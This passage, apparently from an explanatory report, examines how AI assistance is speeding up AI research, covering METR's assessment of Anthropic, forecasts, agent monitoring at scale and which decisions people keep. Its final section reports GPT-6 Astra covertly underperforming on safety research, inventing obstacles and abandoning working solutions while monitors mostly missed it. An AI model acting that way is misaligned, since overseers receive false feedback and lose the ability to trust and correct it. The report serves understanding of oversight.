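A saving of 1% implies that the kernel took up about 5% of the training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only that 5%. This limit is an example of Amdahl's law, which Anthropic also applies to its own work, where human review has become a bottleneck because Claude now writes code faster than people can review it.

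Still, 1% of a frontier training run is a lot of computing, and Gemini helped make Gemini's training more efficient. But the figures don't show that the process was recursive.

### From faster staff to faster progress

It is surprisingly hard to work out what eight times as much code does for research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used a standard economic model to estimate it. Research output $Y$ depends on the amount of code $q_n$ and on everything else $q_o$, such as thinking and writing:

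$$Y = q_n^{\beta}\, q_o^{1-\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If the amount of code is multiplied by $M$ and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by $M^\beta$. For example, if a researcher spent half their time coding before AI and now produces eight times as much code, their output is multiplied by $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8.

Kwa's own estimate is about 2.5, because AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code. If Claude also writes wordier code than people do, the figure could fall to about 2. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

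When researchers work faster, progress speeds up by a smaller factor, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa cites a rough formula in which progress grows as the 0.55 power of labour, so 2.8 times the labour would give about 1.8 times the progress with the same computing power. Anthropic assumes that extra labour helps much less. It estimated that doubling its overall progress would require productivity gains about ten times larger than those it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean roughly a fortyfold gain, and suggests that about fivefold would be enough. If progress is a fixed power of labour in both cases, a fourfold productivity gain would speed up progress by about 1.8 times if doubling it takes a fivefold gain, and by about 1.3 times if doubling it takes a fortyfold gain.

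The productivity figures, which come from surveys, are also uncertain. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey was weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

METR has since tried to measure progress more directly. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They tentatively estimate that AI assistance caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI help alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one.

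The estimate is very uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4.

Outsiders also can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, for fear of helping competitors. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment is still more independent than Anthropic's own index, because METR could report its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing.

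Future estimates may be harder to make. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

### Models on Epoch AI's own tasks

Epoch AI tested six recent models on work that its staff do. None met the standard for employees, including the two that led Epoch's general index of capabilities, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch published the result in November 2026 and summarises it in *Our latest work*.

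The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent with this bias would judge its own research poorly, even if it ran the experiments well.

This is consistent with Anthropic's figure of 26%. Claude can lead a task and still need a supervisor to correct the result, whereas Epoch AI wanted work as good as an employee's. Epoch AI also studies trends in AI and doesn't train frontier models, so its tasks have fewer automatic checks than a task like speeding up a kernel. Two Claude models did match a contractor at one of its tasks, analysing a data centre. Anthropic may also have stronger models in-house than those Epoch AI could test.

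### Forecasts, algorithms and computing power

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts earlier. All the forecasters who wrote the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is slightly later, in March 2028.

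Mowshowitz quotes a different forecast, which extends the trend in Anthropic's index. In it, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027, and nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. But the index covers only a few months, and the easiest tasks to automate have probably come first. Choosing which research to do may take much longer to automate than coding did. Anthropic replies that most progress in AI comes from many small experiments, so automating those would speed up progress considerably even if people kept choosing the direction.

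How much AI models can improve their successors depends partly on whether progress comes from better algorithms or more computing power. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, concludes that algorithms have contributed more to capability growth in recent years. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, adds that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, which is less than outsiders usually estimated. If Kaplan is right, agents that find better algorithms could produce much stronger models without much larger training runs.

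But researchers need computing power to find those algorithms, and Kaplan still considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Ten times as many agents can propose ten times as many experiments, but they can't run them all on the same number of processors. Agents with better judgement would waste less computing power on unpromising experiments. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

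### Which decisions people kept

People have given up the choice of method more clearly than any other decision in AI development. Anthropic's staff often supply only a goal, and Claude works out how to reach it. People still set the main goals at both Anthropic and OpenAI. At OpenAI, they also judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning while it improved its monitoring.

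People and Claude share the work of evaluation. People wrote the scoring rules for Anthropic's research on weak supervisors, but Claude reviews every proposed change to the company's code, judges whether coding sessions succeeded and rates how much of the research is automated. Claude therefore supplies some of the feedback that people use to decide how much freedom to give it.

People can also read only a tiny part of what the agents do. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering in August. IT之家 reports that one monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of their actions. Another flagged about 100,000 records of finished work each week, of which around 50 went to a person for review.

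### When an agent does worse work without saying so

An agent that chooses how to do research can also choose how much effort to put in. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research and didn't tell anyone. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. To measure the effect, the company gave it matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. It completed about 16% of the graded items when the stated purpose was to improve capabilities and about 10% when it was safety. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

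The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks it would arguably have been right to refuse many of them openly. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but the company did not find the exact cause.

When an agent refuses to run an experiment, researchers know they need another way to do it. If the agent instead does poor work and hides it, they get false feedback, because a good idea that the agent barely tried looks the same as a bad idea that failed. They may then drop the good idea, and the next model will lack whatever safeguard it would have provided. In this case, OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.
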